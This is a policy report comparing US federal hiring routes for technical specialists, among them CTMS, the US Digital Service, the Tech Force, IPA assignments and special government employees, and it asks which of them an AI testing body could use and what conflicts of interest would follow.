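The first CTMS hire took six months, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*. The department does not seem to publish an average hiring time for CTMS. Its figures for other jobs are hard to compare because some of its agencies start counting when an application arrives and others when they post the job, according to a GAO review covered by FEDagent's *DHS Needs Better Processes to Hire Priority Staff*.

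The talent pool should have made later hires faster. It held more than 1,000 people by mid-2024, and Hysen told Congress that managers could start with candidates who had already passed the first tests, Federal News Network reported. But the pool doesn't shorten security vetting, which he said sometimes determined how long hiring took. Of the 345 people with offers, 156 had not started by May 2024. Some were presumably waiting for clearance, and others had probably given up.

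CBS News' *Cybersecurity agency's top recruits decimated by DOGE cuts* reports that Paula Davis, a specialist at the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is separate from CAISSI), waited 13 months between her offer letter and her first day. It does not say whether she was hired through CTMS, but CTMS recruits who need clearances go through the same kind of vetting.

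### Firings in 2025 and rebuilding in 2026

In February 2025 CISA dismissed 130 probationary employees. CTMS staff were especially exposed because their probation lasts three years. A former CISA personnel official told CBS News that close to 99% of CTMS staff were still on probation. CISA had 142 CTMS employees but would not disclose how many it had fired.

One of them was Kelly Shaw, who had managed a program that monitors networks in the power grid, pipelines and water systems for intruders. She had been at CISA for nearly three years. In an ordinary competitive-service job, her probation would have ended after one year.

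An agency that hires on test scores may want a long probation to see how people work. But the department's long probation adds risk for experts who would give up secure, much better paid jobs, and its system was meant to attract such experts.

By August 2026 CISA had lost roughly a third of its staff, and House Democrats had asked GAO to determine what abilities had gone with them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*). The next month CISA was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild core teams (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*), but they were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). It is unclear how many of them applied through CTMS, although CISA had said in late 2025 that it would rely fully on the system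 to recruit and keep its cyber staff.

### The retention bonuses

CISA made that promise because it was ending an older scheme. In 2015, while CTMS existed only in law, CISA's predecessor began paying retention bonuses of 10% to 25% of salary to cyber staff who might leave for better-paid jobs. CISA later called the bonuses a temporary solution until CTMS was ready, but it was still paying them in 2026.

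In September 2025 the department's inspector general reported that CISA had mismanaged the bonuses, which were meant for a small group with rare skills. CISA paid out more than $138 million between 2020 and 2024. According to ExecutiveGov, it widened the eligibility rules temporarily and then kept using the wider rules after they expired. It had no detailed procedures for applying the rules and did not manage the scheme centrally, and MeriTalk reported that the department gave it little regular guidance.

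The auditors found 240 recipients whose jobs were not directly related to cybersecurity, according to FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program*. Staff without critical cyber skills received $21,000 to $25,000 a year. Two recipients were administrative officials who helped oversee bonus approvals, MeriTalk reported. The auditors also questioned $1.4 million in back pay to 348 people, or about $4,000 each, Smalley reported in *DHS inspector general*.

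The proven waste is less than the full $138 million. The questioned back pay is 1% of that total, and the 240 people outside cybersecurity would have received about a fifth of it even if all of them had collected bonuses for the full five years. Auditors could not fully account for the rest because CISA's personnel office had kept no records of who received bonuses or how much. Some of that money may well have kept good people in their jobs, but CISA could not show that it did.

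CISA accepted all eight of the inspector general's recommendations, which included tracking recipients, checking their eligibility every year and considering whether to recover wrong payments. Some staff complained to Cybersecurity Dive that the report lacked context and would give the Trump administration an excuse to end the bonuses.

Within about three months, CISA had decided to remove staff outside cybersecurity from the scheme on 4 April 2026 and everyone else by 30 September. Nearly half of all CISA employees were receiving bonuses, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025).

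CTMS could in principle pay CISA's bonus recipients the same amount as salary, but the department's rules do not allow it to move existing federal employees into the system without competition. A CISA engineer about to lose a bonus would have to apply and pass the tests like an outside applicant. CISA's acting director said that such staff might transfer. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a person familiar with the plans doubted CISA could transfer them within a year, because more than 70% of its Cybersecurity Division received the bonuses.

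AISI's technical allowance could drift in the same way, because it is also extra pay on top of an ordinary grade. But AISI has around a hundred technical staff, so it can easily keep a list of who gets the allowance and why.

### Designing a new system or using existing powers

A few months before CTMS opened, the department ran a 60-day hiring drive for cybersecurity staff. It filled 12% of more than 2,000 vacancies, according to an announcement carried by CSIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored information center. The drive therefore hired at least 240 people in two months under existing powers, while CTMS took two and a half years to hire 189. However, the drive may have counted people who were already close to being hired, and existing powers did not let the department pay them more than usual. The department still had nearly 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies in June 2024.

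When the department wanted AI experts quickly, it went back to an existing power, direct hire. In February 2024 it announced an "AI Corps" of 50 specialists, and by late June seven had started and another 19 were completing the entry process. CTMS, by comparison, had hired about four people in its first nine months. Hysen told Congress that CTMS would not be the answer for every position.

A custom system can still be worth building if the department uses existing powers in the meantime. Direct hire brings people in sooner but cannot match industry salaries, and a department that needs thousands of specialists for decades has time to recover the cost of a better pay system. CTMS was supposed to be that kind of investment. Its $62 million design cost would have been $31,000 per person over 2,000 hires, but it came to $328,000 for each of the 189 people hired by May 2024, before salaries and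 operating costs.

### Whether a testing body could use such a system

CAISI cannot use CTMS because the law covers only Homeland Security's own cybersecurity work. If the department set up a team to test AI models' hacking abilities, that team might qualify. Hysen also wanted to extend the system to AI specialists. Other agencies could use it only if Congress passed a new law.

A testing body of a few dozen people could not justify designing its own version of this system. The same design cost would come to $1.9 million per person for a staff of 33, roughly the number CAISSI's 2026 budget would pay for. The work would probably take years even on a smaller scale, and NIST's power to make fifteen special appointments lasts only five years. CAISSI's parent department, Commerce, is also poorly prepared for the work. When GAO checked how departments planned their cybersecurity workforces, Homeland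 Security fully met 14 of the 15 recommended practices, and Commerce met three.

A small testing body does not need most of what Homeland Security built. Work levels, salary structures and career paths help managers treat thousands of employees consistently, but a director with thirty specialists can set each salary individually under a legal cap and write down the reasons. The talent pool is worth copying, because a testing body could assess people before a vacancy arises and keep them eligible for a year. If the law allows, it should start their security vetting at the same time, since a candidate who still has to wait 13 months for clearance would arrive too late to work on the next model.

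## Short-term recruits: the US Digital Service, the 2023–24 AI hiring drive and the Tech Force

Homeland Security tried to make a federal career attractive to cyber experts, but several other American programs have asked technologists to serve for only a year or two. Someone who expects to return to industry may accept a government salary for that long, and the government can justify skipping much of the usual competitive hiring process because the job is temporary. A central office usually recruits and tests the candidates, and agencies then choose from those who passed or borrow them for a project.

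Many of these recruits join under Schedule A, a part of the excepted service for jobs that agencies cannot sensibly fill through the usual examinations. Agencies do not have to score and rank every applicant, but they still have to check backgrounds, and veterans' preference usually applies.

### The US Digital Service

The Obama administration founded the US Digital Service in August 2014. The government's health insurance website, HealthCare.gov, had failed at its launch the previous October, and a small team that included Silicon Valley engineers had repaired it over the winter. Mikey Dickerson, a Google engineer from that team, became the service's first head. The service was based in the Executive Office of the President and sent small teams to agencies whose systems were in trouble.

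US Digital Service staff joined for terms of up to four years. The service ran its own recruitment, and its engineers and designers interviewed applicants in their own fields. In 2019 it worked with OPM to test the same idea in ordinary competitive hiring, with specialists rather than personnel staff deciding who was qualified.

By April 2024 the US Digital Service employed more than 200 people, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a report to President Biden. Its teams had helped to rebuild the Department of Veterans Affairs' website and to build the site where households ordered free covid tests in 2022. A website has a launch date, so a recruit on a two-year term can often finish a project and hand it to the agency.

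After Biden called for AI experts in October 2023, 3,109 people applied to the US Digital Service, 507 of them with AI-related skills. The service had hired one AI specialist by the end of March 2024 and planned to hire seven more by the end of August. Those eight hires would be about one for every 63 applicants with AI-related skills.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign. In February the new managers dismissed about 40 staff. Another 21 then resigned together, writing that they would not use their skills to compromise core government systems. The two groups equalled about three in ten of the service's April 2024 staff. Congress had never written the service's purpose into law, so the president could change it by executive order. Congress has not written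 CAISI's purpose into law either.

### The AI hiring drive of 2023–24

Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 told agencies to recruit AI specialists quickly. Government Executive (2024) reported that within about two months OPM had approved direct hire for AI jobs across the government and temporary Schedule A appointments for staff carrying out the order. Direct hire covered six kinds of job, including computer scientist, data scientist and IT specialist. The Schedule A appointments could last up to four years.

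Agencies used direct hire for only about 30% of their AI job notices, the AI and Tech Talent Task Force found. Personnel offices may have preferred the ordinary process because they knew it. Job fairs seem to have worked well. At one in autumn 2023, 32 agencies advertised about 100 jobs to 4,500 people and made more than 100 hires.

The government's target was about 750 hires, more than the "over 500" usually quoted. That total excludes the Pentagon, which had its own plan to hire thousands. Agencies had hired more than 150 people by the end of March 2024, and three fellowship programs, including the Digital Service, had added 22. The programs planned to hire 72 more by the end of August, and agencies planned to hire over 500 more by September 2025. Agencies said they would still need another 350 people after these hires.

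By November 2024 the drive had brought in over 250 AI practitioners, according to OPM (2024). If that count is comparable with the earlier count of 172, agencies and programs hired about 34 people a month in the first five months and about 11 a month in the next seven. The counts may not be comparable, because the earlier one included "AI-enabling" jobs, such as lawyers, product managers and recruiters, and OPM may have used a narrower definition later. Even so, those 172 hires and the 72 planned fellows add up to 244, so agencies probably added few people of their own after March.

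Bennett (2025), in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, reported in TIME that the government had dismissed most of these recruits by late April 2025. Angelica Quirarte, who had helped to recruit about 250, estimated that only 10%, or about 25 people, remained, according to The Independent. This is one recruiter's estimate, and some of those who left probably did so by choice.

Many recruits were easy to dismiss because they were still on probation, as Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* explains. The planned dismissals at NIST, CAISI's parent, were part of the same wave. If Quirarte is right, the typical recruit served about a year at most, though the appointments could have lasted much longer. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, warned that experts considering government jobs might now reconsider.

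The direct-hire power outlasted the people. Agencies can use it for AI jobs through 2028, according to the America First Policy Institute.

### The Tech Force

On 15 December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, for up to two years each. The government was short of technologists partly because so many had recently left. By spring 2026 more than 16,500 federal IT workers had left since Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). A full class of 1,000 would replace about 6% of them.

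OPM advertises the Tech Force jobs and tests the applicants, and agencies hire from its list and pay the salaries. Most recruits join at grade 13 or 14, on about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Applicants go through a technical test, a résumé review and a screening interview. Agencies may then hold their own interviews, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said at a Federal News Network event (2026).

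The America First Policy Institute reports that more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the Tech Force in the first month. Applications closed on 2 February, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank. The latest count is 500 engineers, from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | OPM aims for 1,000 hires by the end of March |
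| Mid-April 2026 | OPM has offered agencies more than 700 vetted candidates |
| Late May 2026 | About 200 hired, about 10 at work |
| June 2026 | About 60 at work |
| Mid-November 2026 | Just about 500 at work |

The first recruits started in mid-May, about 100 days after applications closed and 150 days after the announcement. The federal average is 101 days, so the shortcut didn't bring in the first recruits any faster. But it did bring in many people at once, with about 88 a month starting between June and November. At that rate, the program would reach 1,000 in spring 2027, a year late.

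Most of the delay came after OPM finished testing recruits. In late May, twenty recruits had accepted jobs for every one who had started. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that bringing recruits on board took a long time even when the Tech Force supplied them. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval scheme for cloud services, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult for the program. His agency temporarily put him on leave after the post.

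An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that the program would reach its goal. Eric Sidle, the housing department's chief information officer, praised the candidates and said he would take 50 to 100 of them if he could.

A place on a central list does not guarantee a job. The Institute for Law & AI points to the Presidential Management Fellows, an older program in which OPM picked finalists and agencies decided whether to hire them. Over its last ten years, on average, half the finalists did not get a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and some candidates probably gave up waiting. The Tech Force has no such fee, but Congress has not set aside money for its salaries, so each agency has to pay them from its own budget.

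### Company leave and company shares

OPM also wanted more than 100 experienced managers to lead the younger recruits, and planned to borrow them from over twenty partner companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. The managers take unpaid leave for one or two years and remain employees of their companies. They also keep any restricted stock units they had already earned. These are promises of company shares that "vest", or are handed over, in instalments, usually only if the employee still works there.

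The arrangement raised a legal question because 18 U.S.C. § 209 makes it a crime for federal employees to accept outside pay for their government work. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that the shares could generally continue vesting. The office looked for an "intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government job. It considered, among other things, how closely the company dealt with the agency, whether the employee could influence the agency on the company's behalf, and whether colleagues on other kinds of leave would receive the same shares.

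In the model case that OPM gave the lawyers, a large listed company had awarded the stock units before anyone discussed government service, and they vested every quarter over three years. If the units were worth $300,000, an employee who resigned at the start would normally lose all of that, while one who took two years' leave would collect $200,000 during the government job, which is more than a year's federal salary.

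The lawyers also assumed that recruits would stay out of anything affecting their own company, as the conflict-of-interest ban in section 208 would require. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026) that this was "where the danger is". He said he would not have let someone who owned AI stock advise the government on AI. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked why the government was using people who might still be beholden to an employer to replace staff it had pushed out.

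OPM replied that the opinion gave "much-needed clarity" and would help to recruit people from industry. Kupor argued in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026) that almost anyone worth recruiting from a technology company has unvested shares, and that shares earned in earlier years are not payment for later government work. His argument is persuasive about section 209, but it doesn't address Painter's concern that an official's decisions could change the value of the shares.

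The dispute has involved few people so far. In late May, the first borrowed manager was about to start at OPM itself, and just over 15 more placements were being arranged.

Nearly every assumption in the opinion would be harder to defend at a testing body. The opinion assumed a recruit who worked on a discrete technology project and had little power to help the company. A manager on leave from OpenAI who joined CAISI would help to judge OpenAI's models or its rivals', and would find it hard to avoid both at so small an agency. The lawyers also said they had not considered the special features of stock units at start-ups. Ian Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares to chair AISI, and a testing body should ask anyone it borrows from an AI developer to do the same.

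### How many hires a two-year term requires

If an office is neither growing nor shrinking, its size equals the number of people it hires each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. OPM's plan to recruit 1,000 people a year on two-year terms would eventually produce a Tech Force of 2,000.

The table applies this rule to a staff of 100, roughly the size of AISI's technical team, and to a staff of 33, roughly what CAISI's 2026 budget would pay for. In the last column, the office starts looking for a replacement only when someone leaves and takes the average 101 days to find one.

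| Average stay | Who has such terms | Hires a year, staff of 100 | Hires a year, staff of 33 | Share of the time a job is filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Presidential Innovation Fellows, a US program for senior advisers | 100 | 33 | 78% |
| 2 years | Tech Force; AISI's temporary specialists | 50 | 17 | 88% |
| 4 years | NIST's longest direct-hire appointments | 25 | 8 | 94% |
| 6 years | The AI Office's longest contracts | 17 | 6 | 96% |

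An office knows when each fixed term ends, so it can avoid most of the gaps in the last column by starting to look for a replacement three or four months earlier. It can't plan for resignations in the same way.

An agency that wants to grow must hire for new positions while also replacing people whose terms end. If all of CAISI's staff were on two-year terms, growing from 33 people to 59, the number the president's 2027 request would fund, would take about 43 hires within a year, 26 for new positions and about 17 as replacements. That is more people than it could employ on its 2026 budget.

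Recruits who need a security clearance also can't see secret material until they get it. The Institute for Law & AI says this usually takes two to six months or more, and two to six months is 8% to 25% of a two-year term. The institute suggests interim clearances, which let people start while investigators finish their work.

Short terms create a conflict of interest particular to testing bodies, because the obvious next employers for their staff are the companies whose models they test. With two-year terms, about a quarter of the staff are within six months of leaving at any moment, and many of them will be looking for their next job. Under section 208, a tester who opens job talks with Google has to stop working on Gemini. The Tech Force's partner companies have agreed to consider its alumni for jobs, which helps recruitment but would make this conflict more common at a testing body.

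### Building tests with people who leave

A good test of whether a model can help make a chemical weapon may take years to build, while repairing a website usually takes months. The test's designers have to find experts, write questions whose answers are hard to guess, check the scoring and keep the answers secret. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, announced an agreement with the American center in February 2025. It published the first benchmark from their partnership, on chemistry, on 28 October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Those 20 months would take up most of a two-year term, although Scale may have spent only part of them on this test.

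Tests also become more valuable with repetition, because officials can compare a new model with the last one only if the method stays the same. When the person who designed the scoring leaves, successors may not know which odd results come from the model and which from the test. Careful notes, shared software and terms that overlap by a few months reduce this loss of knowledge, but a permanent core of staff would help more. If 11 of CAISSI's 33 staff were permanent and the other 22 came for two years, the center would need about 11 recruits a year, compared with 17 if all 33 served two-year terms, and the permanent staff would remember why earlier tests were designed as they were.

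There is also a good case for turnover. Kupor argues that federal employees are under 2% of American workers and that the government benefits from what the other 98% have learned. His argument is especially strong for AI testing, because knowledge of how companies train and protect their models goes out of date quickly. An engineer who left Google two years ago may know little about how the company built its current models. A newcomer from industry can tell colleagues which safeguards are weak and which tests the companies have already trained their models to pass.

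The Tech Force mostly recruits people at the start of their careers, who lack this knowledge. The borrowed managers are more likely to have it, but their shares would keep them from working on the models they know best. A testing body that wants fresh knowledge should look for people who have recently left a company and are willing to sell their shares. They would be most useful for attacking models to find weaknesses, where new techniques matter more than continuity of staff.

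Recruits on two-year terms can stay in government afterward. The US Digital Corps, an earlier program for young technologists, moved its fellows into permanent jobs after two years. Tech Force recruits may apply to stay on, and a new House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the president could do much the same by executive order, allowing agencies to hire former fellows without a new competition for up to three years.

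### Whether a testing body could ask for these recruits

Nobody seems to have published how many people the American center got from the 2023–24 drive. The task force told Biden that recruits would help ensure that powerful models were safe, and the center was hiring its first staff at the same time. There is no public account of a Tech Force recruit working there either. The program's list of projects doesn't include testing models, though the Institute for Law & AI argues that it would fit and that the national security work might attract better applicants.

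CAISSI could ask for recruits now. A June 2026 memo to all agencies, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026), listed 911 Tech Force candidates who had passed OPM's tests: 431 software engineers, 209 data analysts and 271 project managers. An agency's personnel office requests access by email, and its managers then review the candidates and choose whom to interview. The jobs were in the Washington area, where NIST has its headquarters, and the government classed them as IT work, like CAISSI's own technical post. The memo also listed 549 graduates of a federal cybersecurity scholarship whom agencies can hire without a competition. They are entry-level, but a team that tests models' hacking abilities could train some of them.

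OPM's tests are general, so the center would still need its own interview to find out who understands language models. A dedicated hiring drive might bring it better-suited candidates. In November Kupor said OPM would add drives for particular departments, like the one it began for NASA in March. The Commerce Department could ask for one on AI testing.

The main obstacle is again money. At IFP's estimate of about $454,000 per employee per year, five recruits would cost almost $2.3 million, nearly a quarter of CAISSI's $10 million appropriation, though junior staff would cost somewhat less. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to give the Tech Force $50 million so that OPM can pay a third of each recruit's salary. CAISSI would still have to pay the other two-thirds and the overheads.

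AISI and the AI Office cannot use the American lists, and both already hire specialists on fixed terms. They could copy the shared list with little effort by sending other parts of government the strong candidates they have no room for, and asking for the same in return.

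## Borrowed and part-time experts, and their conflicts of interest

A testing body that cannot persuade an expert to leave a job can sometimes share the expert with the employer. US agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, appoint part-time officials, and host visiting researchers. These people can often start sooner than ordinary recruits. But they still have an outside employer, and in AI that employer or its donors may have a stake in the test results.

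### How an IPA assignment works

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits. Companies cannot lend staff under the act, so CAISSI, the American testing center known as CAISI until autumn 2026, could borrow a Stanford professor but not an OpenAI engineer. The person must have held a career job with the lender for at least 90 days, and student research assistants do not qualify, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*.

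The agency, the lender and the employee agree the terms in writing and don't need OPM's approval. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. It can be full-time, part-time or intermittent. Either organisation can end it at any time, and it must end at once if the employee leaves the lender. Usually the lender keeps paying the employee, and the agency reimburses all, some or none of the cost.

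Because the lender sets the salary, federal pay ceilings do not apply. In 2017, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research at American universities, had 162 borrowed staff. Of these, 63 earned more than $187,000, then the maximum for senior federal executives, according to GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018). They averaged about $224,000, and the best paid earned about $311,000, more than NIST could pay its fifteen special appointees in 2025. But an agency using the act can only match what a university or nonprofit already pays, so the act does little to close the pay gap with AI companies.

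NSF now normally asks institutions to cover 10% of the salary and benefits of staff they lend it. On those terms, a professor earning $224,000, with benefits worth 31% of salary, would cost CAISI about $264,000 a year before travel and housing, or 2.6% of its appropriation.

Borrowed staff must follow most federal ethics laws, including the criminal ban on working on matters that affect their own finances. The ban also covers their home employer's finances, so a Stanford professor would have to stay out of decisions that affected Stanford's finances. After leaving, borrowed staff may not represent anyone before the government on specific matters they handled. Energy Department officials told GAO that some candidates had turned down assignments because of such restrictions (*Personnel Mobility Program*, 2022).

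Officials at all four agencies GAO examined said that borrowing someone was quicker and easier than hiring or contracting, but GAO did not report how many days it took. The agencies mostly found people through existing relationships, which saves weeks of advertising but gives people they don't know no chance to apply. Borrowed staff still need background checks, and a reasonable guess is that a first assignment takes one to three months to arrange. Once an intermittent agreement is in place, the agency could call the same person back within days, fast enough to help test a model that arrives with little warning.

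Few agencies take advantage of this. Each of the four brought in fewer than 100 people a year under the act between 2016 and 2020. Officials said many program offices did not know about it.

### What auditors found at the National Science Foundation

NSF is a useful comparison for a testing body because its borrowed scientists help decide which research gets funded, and their own universities are among the applicants. Lerner (2015), then the NSF inspector general, told Congress in *Is NSF Properly Managing its Rotating Staff?* that each borrowed scientist cost on average over $36,000 a year more than a permanent employee in a similar job, because of higher salaries and benefits, housing costs, and payments for lost consulting income. The four-year limit on their assignments also caused almost constant turnover, especially among senior leaders.

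Lerner described one scientist who reviewed several proposals that included letters of support from her own university. She had written one of the letters and had recently worked with the applicants. NSF knew about her conflict when she arrived but made no plan to manage it. She finished her ethics training on the last day of the year, about nine months after starting, and filed her financial disclosure late.

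NSF's ethics official asked for an independent check of the awards. The scientist's supervisor assured his managers that her conflict had done no harm before he received the first reviewer's assessment, which found little justification for the award. NSF did not tell a second reviewer about the conflicts. Soon after the scientist left, her university applied for $14 million for a project she would lead. The application used a new identification number for her, so NSF's system did not warn staff that she was still in her one-year cooling-off period.

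Two years later, the NSF Office of Inspector General's *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017) described a broader weakness. Staff with a conflict saw a warning when they opened a file, but they could click past it. Auditors asked three borrowed scientists to try, and all three got in. One could read the confidential reviews of her own proposal. NSF replied that the risk was too low to justify changing the controls.

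A testing body could avoid this problem fairly easily by blocking staff with conflicts of interest from a company's files. It has more reason to do so than NSF, because an unreleased model's test results could be very valuable to a competitor.

The most serious case concerned an executive whose employer did not belong to the IPA scheme. A second institution, which did, gave the executive an unpaid research post so that NSF could borrow them. NSF agreed to a salary of $250,000, and the institution falsely certified that it had been paying that amount, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Vetting Process* (2023). Federal prosecutors declined the case. The auditors did not choose the 25 assignments they examined at random, so this case is weak evidence of how common such arrangements are.

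Borrowed staff can lead projects, but OPM's guidance does not let them rate, reward or discipline federal employees. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found that NSF still had 27 borrowed supervisors in October 2024, who directly managed 197 people. NSF agreed to stop the practice. CAISSI could therefore put a borrowed biologist in charge of building a test, but it would need a federal employee to manage the team.

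### The White House adviser from Georgetown

An outside employer's donors can create a conflict that ethics laws do not cover. Ben Buchanan worked on AI policy in the Biden White House while on loan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Georgetown kept paying him and the government reimbursed the university every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

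The center had received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them.

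In 2024, Republican Senator Ted Cruz complained to several agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. He argued that large AI companies were in effect influencing the administration from inside. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He noted that Trump had also used the act to recruit AI experts.

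The evidence does not support Cruz's stronger claim. The government reimbursed Buchanan's salary, and nobody has shown that a donor told him what to do. Donors often choose to fund people who already agree with them. But Cruz had a point about the gap in the law. Buchanan had to stay out of matters affecting Georgetown's finances, but not those affecting the investments of the donors his center depended on. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

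A testing body that borrows someone from a think tank should ask who funds the person's job there, and publish the answer.

### Special government employees

A special government employee is a temporary federal official whom an agency expects to serve no more than 130 days in any 365. The person may be paid or unpaid and can keep a private job, but is fully subject to the ban on working on matters that affect their own finances or their outside employer's. The law against outside pay for government work does not apply, however, and most part-time officials file only a confidential financial disclosure. A rule reproduced by FindLaw lets the Office of Government Ethics waive public disclosure for jobs that would normally require it, if the person's services are specially needed and a conflict is unlikely.

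Agencies can appoint experts and consultants this way without a competition, so an appointment could take days or weeks if the person needs no clearance. If each model took ten working days, one part-time expert could help with thirteen models a year, or roughly half of Google's releases at its autumn 2026 pace.

The best-known recent special government employee was Elon Musk, who led DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign, in early 2025 while running several companies. One of them, SpaceX, had received about $3.3 billion in unclassified federal revenue over the previous twelve months, according to Defense One's *Ethics concerns surround Musk's dual role as defense CEO, federal employee* (2025). In the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk shielded by ethics loophole as Trump 'special government employee'* (2025), Richard Painter, the former Bush ethics lawyer who also criticised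 the Tech Force's share rules, objected that such officials handle matters affecting their businesses without publicly disclosing their finances.

The White House said that Musk was following the law, would file a confidential disclosure, and would step back if a conflict arose. He left at the end of May, about 130 days after the inauguration. Outsiders could not easily judge whether he had stepped back when he should have, because they could see neither his disclosure nor a list of the decisions he had avoided.

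Public Citizen, a watchdog group, found that the administration had also given special government employee status to at least a dozen other people in high-level roles, including White House advisers and officials at the Treasury, Homeland Security and OPM. The group called this an abuse of the status and said the public could not tell whose interests the officials were serving. Its complaint about secrecy is stronger than its suggestion that they escaped the conflict rules, since the main criminal ban still applied to them. GAO, Congress's auditor, later counted 206 DOGE staff who had held posts in the Executive Office of the President between January 2025 and January 2026 (*DOGE*, 2026). That figure covers all kinds of appointment, not just special government employees.

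The problem predates Musk. *SGE Ethics Enforcement Reform Act of 2025* (2025), a summary by Senator Warren's office of a bill to tighten the rules, lists cases from Trump's first term. One was Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive who ran the government's Covid vaccine program as a contractor, outside the rules for federal employees. He sold his Moderna shares but kept about $10 million in GSK, whose vaccine partnership with Sanofi received money from the program. Slaoui had real expertise, as an AI company engineer would, and the program delivered vaccines very quickly. But his contract let him keep a stake that the criminal ban would have forced a federal employee to sell or work around.

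A testing body could avoid this much secrecy by appointing only people who agree to publish their holdings, as the EU does with its scientific panel.

### Guest researchers at NIST

In December 2025, CAISI invited experts to express interest in working with it, and mentioned guest researcher arrangements, federal jobs and work with nonprofits. It did not describe the terms or how soon a guest researcher could start.

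NIST has long hosted visiting scientists under such agreements. The scientists usually stay on the payroll of a university, company or other sponsor, and the agreement sets the rules on intellectual property and confidential information. NIST does not need a vacancy or a hiring competition to bring them in, but it still has to vet them and settle the terms. That probably takes several weeks, and longer for a foreign citizen.

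Guests are generally not federal employees, so the criminal ban does not normally apply to them. That may not matter much for a physicist measuring a new material, but if a guest tested a model made by their own employer, the agreement would be the only protection. CAISSI should appoint guests as special government employees before they evaluate particular companies' models, or keep them off those evaluations. Guests without that appointment can still build tests, study scoring methods and work with public models.

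### Paul Christiano's appointment

The dispute over Paul Christiano's appointment to the American center in 2024 also concerned outside ties, though he was not a borrowed expert. Some NIST employees feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo reportedly chose him herself, and one of two anonymous sources told VentureBeat that the department had rushed him through hiring without anyone knowing.

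The public reply came from Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. He also argued that a quick hire deserved praise because Biden's executive order on AI had set tight deadlines. But he understood why NIST's scientists were uneasy about measuring hypothetical risks, and he said that department leaders had to protect the agency's methods. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director had not answered VentureBeat's questions by publication.

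The critics focused on Christiano's beliefs, which conflict-of-interest laws don't regulate. His institutional ties were easier to check. He had founded a research group whose evaluation team became METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and he had been a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. He gave up the Anthropic role when he joined the government, and because the trustees have no financial stake in the company, he had nothing to sell. But an ethics rule normally keeps officials out of specific matters involving any organisation they served as a trustee, director or employee in the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. The Commerce Department does not seem to have said how it applied that rule to him.

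Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, under an administration with little sympathy for his critics or his backers. No public evidence has emerged that his views distorted a test, but this is less reassuring than it would be at AISI because the center publishes few of its results. A short public statement listing his past roles and any companies whose models he could not assess would have answered some of the concerns in 2024.

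### An evaluator who owns Google shares

Suppose an engineer who left Google two years ago joins CAISI with $400,000 of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. In the engineer's first year, the center evaluates 24 models, of which eight are from Google, twelve from its American rivals and four from China. The ethics rules allow four ways to handle the shares.

The engineer could keep them and recuse, which would leave sixteen evaluations. If ethics officials extended the recusal to Google's American rivals, only four would remain, all of Chinese models. The engineer could still build general tests that do not single out a company, but a team of about 33 may have nobody else with the skills to run them on Google's models.

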